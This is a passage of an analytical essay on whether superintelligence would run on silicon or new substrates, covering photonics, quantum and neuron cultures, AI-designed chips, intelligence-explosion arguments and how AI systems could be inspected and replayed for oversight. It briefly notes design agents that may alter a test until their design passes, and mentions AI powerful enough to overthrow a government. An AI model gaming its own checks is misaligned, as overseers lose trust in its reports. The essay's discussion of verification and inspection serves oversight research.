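Neural networks lost this lottery for a long time. Researchers had worked out most of the necessary mathematics by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation and the layout that image-recognition networks later used. But computers then carried out instructions one after another, and every number had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory, which made multiplying large tables of numbers very slow. Engineers built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, including an analogue one in 1991, but each revision cost too much without a consumer market to pay for it. Networks with many layers became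 practical only after researchers began running them on GPUs, which were designed for graphics.

Most language models are transformers, a kind of network that runs well on GPUs, and chip designers now tune new accelerators to transformers, which adds to their advantage. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lock researchers into one class of model while they neglect others that might be better in the long run. Its example is text diffusion, in which a model repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of writing it token by token. Hooker describes an earlier case, from 2019, in which an image-recognition design called a capsule network ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on accelerators.

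A new device that is good at something GPUs do badly starts with almost nothing to run, because researchers have spent more than a decade keeping the methods that run well on GPUs and dropping the rest. The safest plan for a company is to build a device that does the multiplying and adding that transformers already need, as many photonic companies do. But then the device competes with silicon on the task engineers have optimized silicon for most.

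The hardware lottery also gives some support to people who expect a new substrate. If present methods won partly by luck, their success is weaker evidence that they are the best, and a much better method might need a machine that nobody has built. Byrnes's undiscovered brain-like algorithm could be such a method, though he expects it to need surprisingly little hardware. Hooker acknowledges that such ideas are hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips.

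Researchers can also influence which chips get built. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for promising hardware before it is widely available, which would help create a market for it. The forward-forward algorithm and Un-0 roughly fit this description. They make a change of substrate easier but also less surprising, since their developers publish the plans years in advance.

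### Nanotubes and the Fifth Generation

People have tried to forecast the next substrate before. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes, microscopic cylinders of carbon, would be a common form of computing circuit by 2019. The idea was plausible at the time, since nanotubes conduct electricity extremely well and physicists had made a transistor from one in 1998.

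Carbon nanotubes proved very hard to manufacture uniformly. In August 2019 engineers at MIT unveiled a working nanotube processor with about 14,000 transistors, when silicon chips had billions. That same month the Russian university Skoltech, in *Neural networks will help manufacture carbon nanotubes* (2019), described nanotube films as "unlikely to become ubiquitous anytime soon" because they were so difficult to make. *What does being on track for the predicted technological singularity mean*, a sympathetic review, treats Kurzweil's forecast as covering 2011 to 2029. Even on that reading, the forecast has only three years left, and nanotubes are nowhere near displacing silicon.

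Outside assessors have also checked Kurzweil's other predictions. In *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), volunteers judged more than half of his predictions for 2019 strongly wrong. His predictions for 2009 did considerably better, with about as many right as wrong. Kurzweil had claimed that 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were correct. *Assessing Kurzweil* concludes that at most 50% were, and its harshest group of assessors put the figure at 30%. Even 30% is much better than guessing, since these weren't yes-or-no questions.

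These scores cover subjects from medicine to telephones, so they don't measure how well Kurzweil predicted substrates. In computing, he predicted methods better than materials. He expected neural networks to be in heavy use by 2019, which many AI researchers in 1999 would have dismissed. But he expected $1,000 to buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by then. At the H100's 2023 price, $1,000 bought only about a three-hundredth of that.

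IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil began studying technological change after noticing that technology businesses often build what they intended but get the timing wrong. Japan's Fifth Generation project is a good example, though a government ran it. The trade ministry launched it in 1982 as a ten-year programme. Earlier generations of computers were named after their parts, such as vacuum tubes or transistors, but the fifth would be defined by its ability to draw logical conclusions from stored facts, using many processors at once.

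The engineers largely built the machines they had promised, on ordinary silicon, for about $400 million. But by the early 1990s cheap general-purpose computers were so fast that few customers wanted a special one, and AI later moved away from hand-written logic. Hooker lists the project among several whose hardware favoured logic programming and was poorly suited to neural networks.

These two famous failures, like the history of EUV, suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate how much the existing technology will improve before its replacement is ready, though they don't prove that the next forecast will fail.

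### Light, qubits and living cells in late 2026

Photonic processors are the closest of the present candidates to ordinary use. The brightness of a beam of light represents a number, a component on the chip dims the beam to multiply that number by a weight, and a detector adds up the light from several beams. In April 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its photonic processor performed 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second on about 80 watts. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 trillion at the same precision, on 700 watts. By these figures, matching one H100 would take about 15 of the photonic processors and about 70% more electricity.

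Other photonic companies are starting to connect their devices to GPUs. On 17 November, the German company Q.ANT showed a new processor at a supercomputing conference in Chicago. It can multiply and perform Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies. Photonics Online's *Q.ANT Unveils NPU Gen 2+* reports that the processor helped run a large language model. According to Peddie (2026), in *Q.ANT brings Fourier transforms into light*, the demonstration combined it with an AMD GPU, and the company plans to sell commercial systems in the second half of 2027. A British public agency will also deploy an optical system from the company Lumai to run AI models. The announcement, Photonics Online's *ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab Deploys Lumai's Optical Compute Technology*, describes this as a world first. These are early deployments, and the Q.ANT system still needs a conventional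 chip.

Light has made more progress in carrying data between electronic chips. Zhang (2026), in *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*, reports that researchers at Peking University linked standard chips with light at 400 gigabits per second. Together with algorithms designed for the system, this made AI models spread over several chips run more than 100 times faster on a ninth of the usual computing resources. The chips doing the arithmetic were FPGAs, the kind of programmable silicon that Thompson used. PsiQuantum, which wants to build a quantum computer out of light, is now adapting its components to route data between GPUs. Downing (2026), in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*, reports that the company's laboratory switch has eight ports, compared with 136 in the mirror-based switches that Google uses. If these projects succeed,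 photonics will make silicon data centres more powerful, and therefore harder to replace.

Quantum computers have further to go. They store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and their programs make the possibilities that lead to wrong answers cancel each other out. Qubits are easily disturbed, so engineers combine many of them into one protected qubit that is more reliable. In December 2024 Google reported doing this with about a hundred qubits on its Willow chip. The protected qubit had a 0.143% chance of error in each cycle of correction, or about one error in 700 cycles. More importantly, adding qubits to the group lowered the error rate, but useful programs will need to run for millions of steps or more. IBM aims to have a machine with 200 protected qubits in 2029.

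Even a reliable quantum computer might do little for AI as people now build it. The best-understood gains are on particular problems, such as factoring large numbers and simulating molecules. An H100 GPU holds 640 billion bits in memory, while a machine with a few hundred qubits would have to load a big collection of text a little at a time. The loading could easily take more time than the quantum program saved.

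One candidate substrate is living cells. In 2022 a team led by the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that a culture of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons had become somewhat better at the video game *Pong* within five minutes. Electrodes under the cells stimulated them in a pattern that depended on where the ball was, and the cells' firing moved the paddle. The cells received a regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and random noise when it missed. A human brain has roughly 100,000 times as many neurons as the culture.

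Cortical Labs began selling a desktop version in 2025 for about $35,000, and says it can keep the cells alive for up to six months. This is mortal computation, because whatever the cells have learned dies with them. Neurons use very little energy, but nobody knows how to train a large culture of them to do anything comparable to what a language model does.

### How long it takes to catch up

These devices start so far behind silicon that even very fast growth would take a long time to close the gap. Suppose a new substrate has a millionth of silicon's installed capacity, meaning the total arithmetic per second of all the machines in use. The new substrate's capacity doubles every six months and silicon's doubles every year. In one year the newcomer grows fourfold and silicon twofold, so the gap halves. A million is about 2²⁰, so the gap has to halve 20 times, which takes 20 years. A newcomer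 that starts at a thousandth, or about 1/2¹⁰, needs 10 years. In general:

years to draw level = log₂(size of silicon's lead) ÷ (newcomer's doublings per year − silicon's doublings per year)

A millionth is a realistic starting point. The Decoder reported in January that the world's AI chips added up to about 15 million H100s, so a millionth is 15 H100s, or a few hundred photonic processors like Lightmatter's. The result depends heavily on the growth rates:

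| Assumption | Starting at a millionth | Starting at a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer doubles every 6 months, silicon every year | 20 years | 10 years |
| Newcomer doubles every 4 months, silicon every year | 10 years | 5 years |
| Newcomer doubles every 6 months, silicon stops growing | 10 years | 5 years |
| Newcomer doubles every 6 months, silicon every 7 months | 70 years | 35 years |
| Both double every year | Never | Never |

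The size of the largest data centre has recently doubled every seven months. If total silicon computing capacity kept growing that fast, a new substrate whose capacity doubled every six months would hardly gain on it.

Silicon capacity probably can't keep doubling every year for decades. In 20 years it would grow a millionfold. Ho and colleagues put the limit on efficiency gains at roughly 200-fold, so most of that growth would have to come from using thousands of times more electricity. Suppose instead that silicon doubles every year for ten years and then stops. A new substrate that starts at a millionth of silicon's capacity and doubles every six months would reach a thousandth of it after ten years and draw level after 15. That would take 30 doublings in a row, a billionfold increase, and few industries have managed anything like it.

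A new substrate wouldn't have to match silicon's total capacity, though, because one company could build a superintelligence with a small share of the world's computing. If a hundredth of silicon's capacity were enough, the newcomers in the first row would need about 13 and 3 years instead of 20 and 10. If superintelligence required only a few H100s' worth of arithmetic, a roomful of experimental devices might be enough today, but that wouldn't make an early surprise on new hardware likely, because someone could just as well write the missing program for a GPU.

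The exception is a method that works only on the new device, because silicon's lead in ordinary arithmetic would then matter little. This would be an extreme case of the hardware lottery, and it is the main way a small stock of unfamiliar machines could produce superintelligence first. Nobody has demonstrated such a method for general intelligence on any of the present candidates.

### Setting this beside the 2026 forecasts

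Several prominent forecasters now expect human-level AI well before any of these dates. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expects AGI in two to three years, down from the three to five he gave earlier in the year. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Both forecasts are for AGI, and superintelligence could come later.

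The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as next year. He argues that AI will soon match the best AI researchers and then compress a great deal of progress into a single year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow a government within a year, if nobody slows down.

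If Patel is right about 2030, a newcomer that starts at a millionth of silicon's capacity and halves the gap every year would have about a hundred-thousandth by then. One that starts at a thousandth would have about 1%. Q.ANT's commercial systems would have been on sale for two or three years. A photonic part could by then be doing some of the arithmetic in a mostly silicon data centre, but a new substrate could hardly have taken over. Silicon also has the advantage in funding. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, expects total investment in AI infrastructure to exceed $10 trillion by the end of the decade.

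In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two disagree mainly about whether AI systems can keep improving AI on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo thinks they probably can, but Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak for much confidence.

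On Erdil's timeline, new hardware has a real chance. The newcomer that starts at a thousandth of silicon's capacity would overtake silicon in about 2036. The one that starts at a millionth would reach about 1% of silicon's capacity by 2040, which could be enough for one large project. EUV took 13 years to go from first prototypes to commercial products, so at the same pace a device with a good prototype today would reach the market in 2039. New hardware would also be more valuable in Erdil's scenario. If better software on the same chips isn't enough to reach superintelligence, builders will need far more computing and have a strong reason to pay for a better substrate.

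Nobody has a reliable record of forecasting superintelligence, so the later dates deserve some weight. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI experts and professional-quality forecasters had both underestimated progress over the past 18 months. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's forecast by the same factor would put AGI between 2028 and 2035, though 18 months of evidence is weak support for a forecast that far ahead.

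Silicon is therefore the likely substrate if superintelligence arrives before about 2035. Between then and the mid-2040s, today's experimental hardware could plausibly do a large part of the computing. After that, alternatives to conventional silicon become more likely still, because Ho and colleagues expect it to reach its efficiency limit around then, and buyers who want more computing per watt will need different hardware.

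A substrate that nobody has yet imagined would take even longer. If someone demonstrated one tomorrow and it took as long as EUV did, products using it would go on sale in 2059. A long run of failures with present methods could allow that much time, and so could a government ban on training more powerful systems, since laboratories could keep developing new devices during the ban. Otherwise, inventing, testing and manufacturing hardware would have to become much faster than it has ever been, and AI itself is the most likely way that would happen.

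## What changes once AI designs the hardware

The case for an unforeseen substrate is strongest for machines that AI designs. People have searched for alternatives to silicon for decades and have a fairly short list of candidates, but a designer far more capable than any person might find other materials. I. J. Good declined to guess what principles the successors of the first ultraintelligent machine would use. New hardware would still have to be manufactured, though, and a designer that thinks faster doesn't speed up manufacturing by the same factor.

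### Three feedback loops

In March 2025, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought described three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, which produce better AI that finds still more of them. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia and ASML, and the improved chips run more AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips.

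Each loop has a different delay. A better training method usually requires a new training run, which takes weeks or months. A new circuit design has to go through a factory, where a wafer can spend three months or more, before anyone can test the chips and install them. Extra factories take longest, typically two years or more to build and equip. A new substrate would have to go through both hardware loops, since someone has to design the device and then build factories that can make it.

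The software loop can therefore run several times before either hardware loop runs once. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* models it with the computing power for experiments held fixed, and assumes that the amount of research AI can do rises in proportion to the quality of its software. The result depends heavily on how quickly good ideas run out. Let r be the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Then:

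time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Forethought guessed there was about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year.

Judging by Google's TPU chips, a realistic length for one chip generation is 13 months. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that three successive TPUs taped out (their finished designs went to the factory) in August 2020, September 2021 and October 2022. Suppose a software generation is one doubling in quality, and the first generation takes three months.

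| r | Each doubling takes | Software doublings in 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | 3 |
| 1 | The same time | 4 |
| 1.5 | 21% less time | 9 |
| 2 | 29% less time | Unlimited |

With r = 1.5, software would become about 500 times better between one chip design and the next. With r = 2, it would improve without limit within about ten months, which is impossible, so a realistic model needs a cap on how good software can get.

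If the software loop speeds up like this, it will probably produce the first superintelligence on existing chips, before any new substrate arrives. If r is below 1, superintelligence may not be possible until hardware improves. That delay would give a new substrate more time to arrive first, but the AI designing it would be less capable.

### AlphaChip and its critics

Engineers have automated much of the chip design that Vinge thought might be too hard for them, mostly with conventional software. It is still unclear how much AI adds.

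The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to put a chip's largest blocks, such as its memory arrays. It places them one at a time and receives a reward when the layout is complete:

reward = −(wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion)

Google's AI method for designing chip layouts scores each layout on wire length, congestion and density. Short wires save time and energy, while crowded areas leave little room for wiring. A computer can calculate these scores quickly, so they are used in place of the finished chip's power use and speed. In *Nature* in 2021, Google's researchers reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts as good as people's or better on all key measures.

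*The False Dawn* (Markov, 2023) disputed this, arguing that two independent evaluations had shown the method to be worse than human designers, commercial software and simulated annealing. Simulated annealing is a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and keeps the improvements. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, so that it doesn't get stuck on a mediocre one.

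Goldie and colleagues replied that Markov had co-written one of the two evaluations without disclosing it and held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software. They said the other evaluation had not first trained AlphaChip on earlier chips, had used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience, and had stopped training too soon. They also pointed out that Google had used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after. A second review by *Nature* ended in their favour in 2024.

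The other evaluation came from a team whose senior member, Andrew Kahng, had helped create an earlier placement method that Google claimed AlphaChip beat. To answer the criticisms, the team repeated its tests in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023, since revised). The team used the pre-trained version of AlphaChip that Google released in 2024, trained it for twice the suggested number of rounds and added designs for more modern chips. Annealing had the better overall score in six of nine cases and shorter wiring in seven. AlphaChip did better in six of the nine on one measure of timing, the total amount by which signals arrive late. Human experts beat AlphaChip in five of the six cases with large designs. On one of these, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours and annealing about 900.

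Google's TPU team has a strong reason to reject bad layouts, so its use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts work. That use is weaker evidence that AI was necessary, because outsiders can't compare the same TPU blocks with layouts made by other methods. Cheng and colleagues note that the original data and code were not fully available as of November 2025. The human experts in their tests needed less than 12 hours per design, so automating this step would barely shorten a 13-month chip generation, at least for designs of that size.

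### Circuits that no person drew

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, resembles Thompson's evolutionary search, but it evolves programs, and a language model proposes the changes. It removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit that helps multiply tables of numbers. Google's engineers checked that the circuit still gave the right results and planned to use it in a future TPU. DeepMind acknowledged that the conventional design software used later in the process had found the same saving. The change was small, and AlphaEvolve wrote it in the standard language of chip design, so engineers could read it.

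AlphaEvolve also sped up a routine that Google uses to train its Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. This is an example of AI helping to produce AI, though a 1% reduction is far from an intelligence explosion.

The designs from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton, which worked with the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, are much stranger. Radio chips need patterns of metal to guide and combine high-frequency signals. Engineers usually build these from familiar shapes such as coils and straight lines. The group instead divided the area into a grid of squares that could each be metal or empty. Even a 20 by 20 grid allows 2⁴⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10¹²⁰, and accurately simulating one is slow. So the researchers trained a neural network to predict quickly how a pattern would behave, and used it to search for good ones.

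The circuits look almost random. The researchers had some of them manufactured and measured them, a stronger check than simulation. Sengupta said that people "cannot really understand them, but they can work better." He said the method still made mistakes that human designers had to correct.

Engineers can use Maxwell's equations, the standard theory of electricity and magnetism, to calculate how one of these circuits will respond to a signal nobody has tried. But they lack the kind of simple reason for each square of metal that would let them improve the design by hand. AI can therefore produce an alien-looking design on a substrate that people understand very well. Thompson's tone circuit is harder to explain, because researchers never fully worked out its physics.

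Engineers can trust the design of a small digital circuit without seeing the reasoning behind it. *CircuitsDNA* (2026) used evolutionary search to find unconventional multipliers that can switch to a less accurate mode to save power. The researchers verified every design they reported and estimated power use from all 65,536 possible pairs of 8-bit inputs. Running every possible input is feasible for a circuit this small, but not for a whole processor.

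### Agents that design processors

In 2026 AI agents began to design complete processors. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an agent that turned a 219-word description of a processor into several versions of a working design in 12 hours without help, down to a layout file ready for a factory. The processor should run at 1.48 GHz and perform about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. The researchers built the agent and checked its work with simulation and design software, so these figures describe a layout and not a manufactured chip. *CHIA* (2026) cites a follow-up in which the agent took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models, which brings its work closer to the chip technology loop.

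*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) added a physical test. A person set the goals and suggested directions, and the agents wrote and improved the design. They ran 115 simulations, turned the design into a configuration for an FPGA 40 times and tested it on a real board four times. An FPGA can show that the logic works, but not how a custom chip with the same logic would turn out.

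Agents have also designed analogue circuits, which are harder to automate because small physical effects change the result. *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026) describes agents that chose and laid out a filter for medical signals. One agent read research papers and proposed ideas, another simulated them, and a third approved the results. All of them ran on Claude Opus 5, so the agent that approved a design could miss the same errors as the agents that produced it.

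These successes are on fairly small designs. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) tested 11 models on 353 tasks in physical design, the work of turning a circuit into a layout. The models were much better at understanding the concepts than at doing the work with real design tools. The tests date from the first half of 2026, and newer models have appeared since, so the gap may have narrowed.

### Why faster design doesn't mean equally fast chips

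*Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) separates the time needed to write a design, to check that it is acceptable, and to make and test the physical object. Suppose a project takes 24 months, with three for writing, 12 for checking and nine for manufacturing and testing. If AI makes the writing 50 times faster, the project still takes about 21 months. If it makes the checking 50 times faster too, the project takes just over nine months, and speeding up writing and checking further can hardly shorten it.

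The largest speed-up Synopsys has reported for a selected part of the work is fiftyfold, and Wang warns against treating it as a gain for the whole project. Checking is also difficult to hand over to an agent, which can misread a requirement and then write tests that contain the same mistake, or change a test until its design passes. Chips also often have to be manufactured more than once. In a 2024 industry survey, only 14% of custom-chip projects reported that their first manufactured version succeeded, and 75% were running late.

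AI could prevent some failed attempts by catching more errors in simulation, which might save more time than writing designs faster. This works best on established hardware, where engineers have accurate models of every component. For a new material, someone first has to make and measure samples to learn what a simulation should contain.

### Chalmers's argument

In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers set out an argument for an intelligence explosion. In his argument, the step from human-level AI to something greater depends on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't adjust the process to get a much cleverer child. Training a neural network is a better candidate, because developers can use more data, more computing power or a better algorithm.

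Chalmers argued that if people build human-level AI, they will probably use a method that can be extended, and that extending it will produce AI that exceeds human intelligence, unless a "defeater" such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents this. He described superintelligence as being as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that AI could reach this level because a more intelligent system would be at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems, so each system could design a better one.

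Chalmers could be right about an intelligence explosion even if every machine in it used silicon, because developers can extend the method for building AI on the same chips or on more of them.

The assumption of proportional gains matters a great deal, though. If each system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, 73 generations produce a thousandfold increase. If each improvement is instead only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), intelligence never reaches three times its starting level. The first few improvements would look almost the same in both cases.

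### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given enough evidence for the growth these arguments assume. Chalmers supports proportional gains by comparing Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, with an average person, who designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been cleverer but couldn't have done what he did.

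Rapid growth often stops. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept accelerating as it had been, but the population is now a little over eight billion.

Thorstad uses the history of silicon chips to show that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18. Companies kept up the pace only by putting far more people and money into research. AI could supply extra researchers by running more copies of itself, but Thorstad points out that the copies would face the same shortage of easy ideas.

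Yet falling research productivity isn't enough to rule out an explosion. If research effort rose about 18-fold, it doubled roughly four times, while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. If research effort had grown in proportion to the chips' power, as it would in a feedback loop, progress would have accelerated. The calculation doesn't show that an explosion will happen, because it ignores the rising cost of factories and transistor counts don't measure intelligence.

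Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess and Go ratings. Whether the gains look linear depends on the scale. On the Elo scale used for these games, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Nobody knows which kind of scale is right for skill at designing AI.

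His point about bottlenecks is more damaging to the idea that a new substrate would arrive quickly. If AI makes nine-tenths of a process instant and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the time that AI can't shorten

EUV printing took 33 years to get from its first images to use in making phone chips. If AI had done nine-tenths of that work instantly, the rest would still have taken more than three years. Robots and better experiments could shorten that time, but even an extremely intelligent designer has to wait while mirrors are polished, materials age and tests run.

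Later systems could still change substrate. Even without an intelligence explosion, AI that was only slightly better than human engineers could find a good new material after decades of work. It would eventually have a reason to look for one, since conventional silicon can probably become only a few hundred times more efficient. Thorstad's objection concerns how soon and how suddenly the change would happen.

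### What can be predicted about unimagined hardware

Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because they couldn't write convincingly about minds greater than their own. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof of a similar limit, that nobody can accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. A person who could do so could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

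Even if the proof is sound, many useful predictions are still possible. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't predict its moves, but they could reasonably expect it to play for a win. Yampolskiy accepts this and collects several arguments about what people might foresee. In one, Bostrom replies to Vinge that some features of the world after superintelligence should be predictable. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and expected competing systems to follow economic logic. If people chose the system's values well, those values would also indicate what it was likely to do. None of these predictions identifies a material, but a designer's aims limit which materials would be useful.

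The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggested using the laws of physics to exclude possibilities. This gives a rough outline of any very powerful computer, whatever its substrate:

- No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second. If a machine's parts take a thousand billion steps a second, a signal can cross only 0.3 millimetres in one step. A large, fast machine must therefore consist of many small regions that do most of their work separately.

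- Erasing information releases heat in any material, as Landauer showed. Doubling the width of a solid block gives it eight times the volume but only four times the surface, so a large machine needs some way to carry heat out from the inside, unless it erases very little.

- Heat and stray particles disturb every physical device. A long computation needs some way to correct errors before they build up, as digital gates do by restoring their voltages.

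These features would look familiar to an engineer who had never seen the material. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital, a website about AI alignment, that makes the same point about a giant alien machine. An observer who found metal pipes in it could guess that the builders wanted something hard that would keep its shape, and superconducting cables would suggest that they wanted to move electricity efficiently. The observer could recognise good engineering without knowing what the machine was for. Evolution offers some support for this. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with lenses, because light behaves the same way for both.

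The designer's aims may also favour certain kinds of hardware. An AI system that wanted to make backups or share what it learned between copies would have a reason to avoid Hinton's mortal chips and choose a substrate that stores information exactly. The machine would probably be digital in some sense, even if its parts weren't made of silicon. This prediction is weaker than the ones from physics, because a system with other aims might give up exact copying to save energy.

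The Princeton circuits show the limits of this argument. They obey familiar equations, but an engineer can't divide them into parts with obvious jobs, as one can with pipes and cables. Human designs have recognisable parts because designers like to keep them separate, but a search program doesn't necessarily do this. An engineer examining an AI-designed machine might recognise the cooling system and the power supply but not understand how the rest computes.

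The limits from physics are also very loose. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could possibly run if all of its mass-energy went into computing:

maximum steps per second = 2 × mass × (speed of light)² ÷ (π × reduced Planck constant)

Seth Lloyd calculated that quantum mechanics limits one kilogram of matter to about 5 × 10⁵⁰ computational steps per second. Meta's Prometheus data centre performs about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second. The two kinds of operation aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is so large that the limit excludes almost nothing an engineer might want to build. A computer running at Lloyd's limit would also have to be as hot as a nuclear explosion, so no practical computer is likely to come close.

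Predictions from physics can fail if the physics is incomplete. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Sun could have shone for only tens of millions of years. His calculation was reasonable given the energy sources known at the time, but physicists hadn't discovered nuclear fusion, and the Sun is more than four billion years old. Physicists now understand ordinary matter far better, so a computer is much more likely to use a new arrangement of known effects than an effect nobody has discovered. But there are far more possible arrangements of atoms than anyone could examine, so a substrate could obey every known law and still be one that nobody has imagined.

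## What could be inspected on each kind of hardware

Engineers can compare the kinds of hardware people have described, but nobody can plan how to inspect a computer made of a material nobody has imagined. The comparison matters for the known-technology claim, which holds that engineers could both build and inspect a superintelligence.

Suppose an AI system that manages a power grid causes a blackout. Investigators need to find the computer that ran it and read the system's state (its weights and whatever else it had in memory). They also want to rerun it on the same inputs to see if it makes the same decision. Then they have to understand what they've read well enough to explain the decision and predict whether it will happen again. They could succeed at any one of these tasks and fail at the others.

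### Copies and replays on digital chips

Digital chips are the easiest to read, because every stored value is a string of 0s and 1s that a computer can copy perfectly. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion weights, which at one byte each take up 671 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Inspectors can check a copy with a hash, a short number that a program calculates from the whole file. Changing one bit almost certainly changes the hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that the model in the laboratory is the one the company deployed.

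To repeat a run, engineers need the model's weights and, because language models usually choose each word partly at random, the random numbers it used. If an agent read web pages, they also need copies of those pages, which may have changed since. If the company logged all of this and fixed the order of the arithmetic, its engineers can reproduce the answer bit for bit. They can then change one input at a time to find out which ones mattered.

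In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed using exact replay to enforce rules on training. Chips would occasionally save a hash of the weights they were working on, and the developer would hand over a record of the training run. Inspectors would rerun short stretches and check that the hashes matched. They wouldn't have to check every chip. If 1% of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examined n chips at random:

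chance of examining at least one of them = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 300 chips the chance is 95%. The scheme fails if the company has chips that the inspectors don't know about.

### 21,000 years of weights

Complete access to the weights is not the same as understanding them. Suppose someone looked at each of V3's weights for one second:

671 billion seconds ÷ 31.6 million seconds per year ≈ 21,000 years

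At 2,000 working hours a year instead of around the clock, one person would need about 93,000 years to read the weights. A staff of 93,000 could finish in one year, but each of them would have seen about seven million numbers. Those numbers mean almost nothing on their own, because the network's abilities come from how the weights combine.

Tracing the model's computation by hand is also impractical. V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights to produce each token, so a person doing one multiplication a second would need nearly 1,200 years for a single token. Interpretability tools help, but they still explain only part of what a model does.

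### Analogue devices drift while people measure them

In an analogue device, even getting the numbers is difficult. Each weight is a physical quantity, such as a conductance, that somebody has to measure, and heat and the measuring circuit add a random error to every reading. Averaging helps, but slowly:

error of the average = error of one reading ÷ √(number of readings)

Taking 100 readings of a component makes the measurement ten times as accurate as a single reading. At a millionth of a second per reading, measuring 671 billion components once each, one after another, would take about eight days, and taking 100 readings of each would take more than two years. A thousand measuring circuits working in parallel could take all 100 readings of every component in 19 hours.

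By then the earliest measurements would be out of date. One common analogue component is phase-change memory, a glassy material that stores a number in how ordered its atoms are. After an engineer sets it, its conductance falls roughly as follows, where t₀ is the time of an earlier measurement:

conductance at time t = conductance at time t₀ × (t ÷ t₀)^−ν

A typical value of ν is 0.05. A component that measures 5 microsiemens one hour after setting would measure about 4.3 after 24 hours. Engineers can correct for the average drift, but ν varies between components. With a ν of 0.04 the component would measure 4.4, and with 0.06 it would measure 4.1.

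If engineers trained a network digitally and copied it to an analogue chip, inspectors can read the original file and check how far the chip departs from it. A mortal chip learns its own settings, so there is no original file to compare it with. Inspectors might also measure the wrong things. Thompson had all 1,800 configuration bits of his tone circuit on his computer, but they didn't show that some of the unconnected cells affected how the circuit worked.

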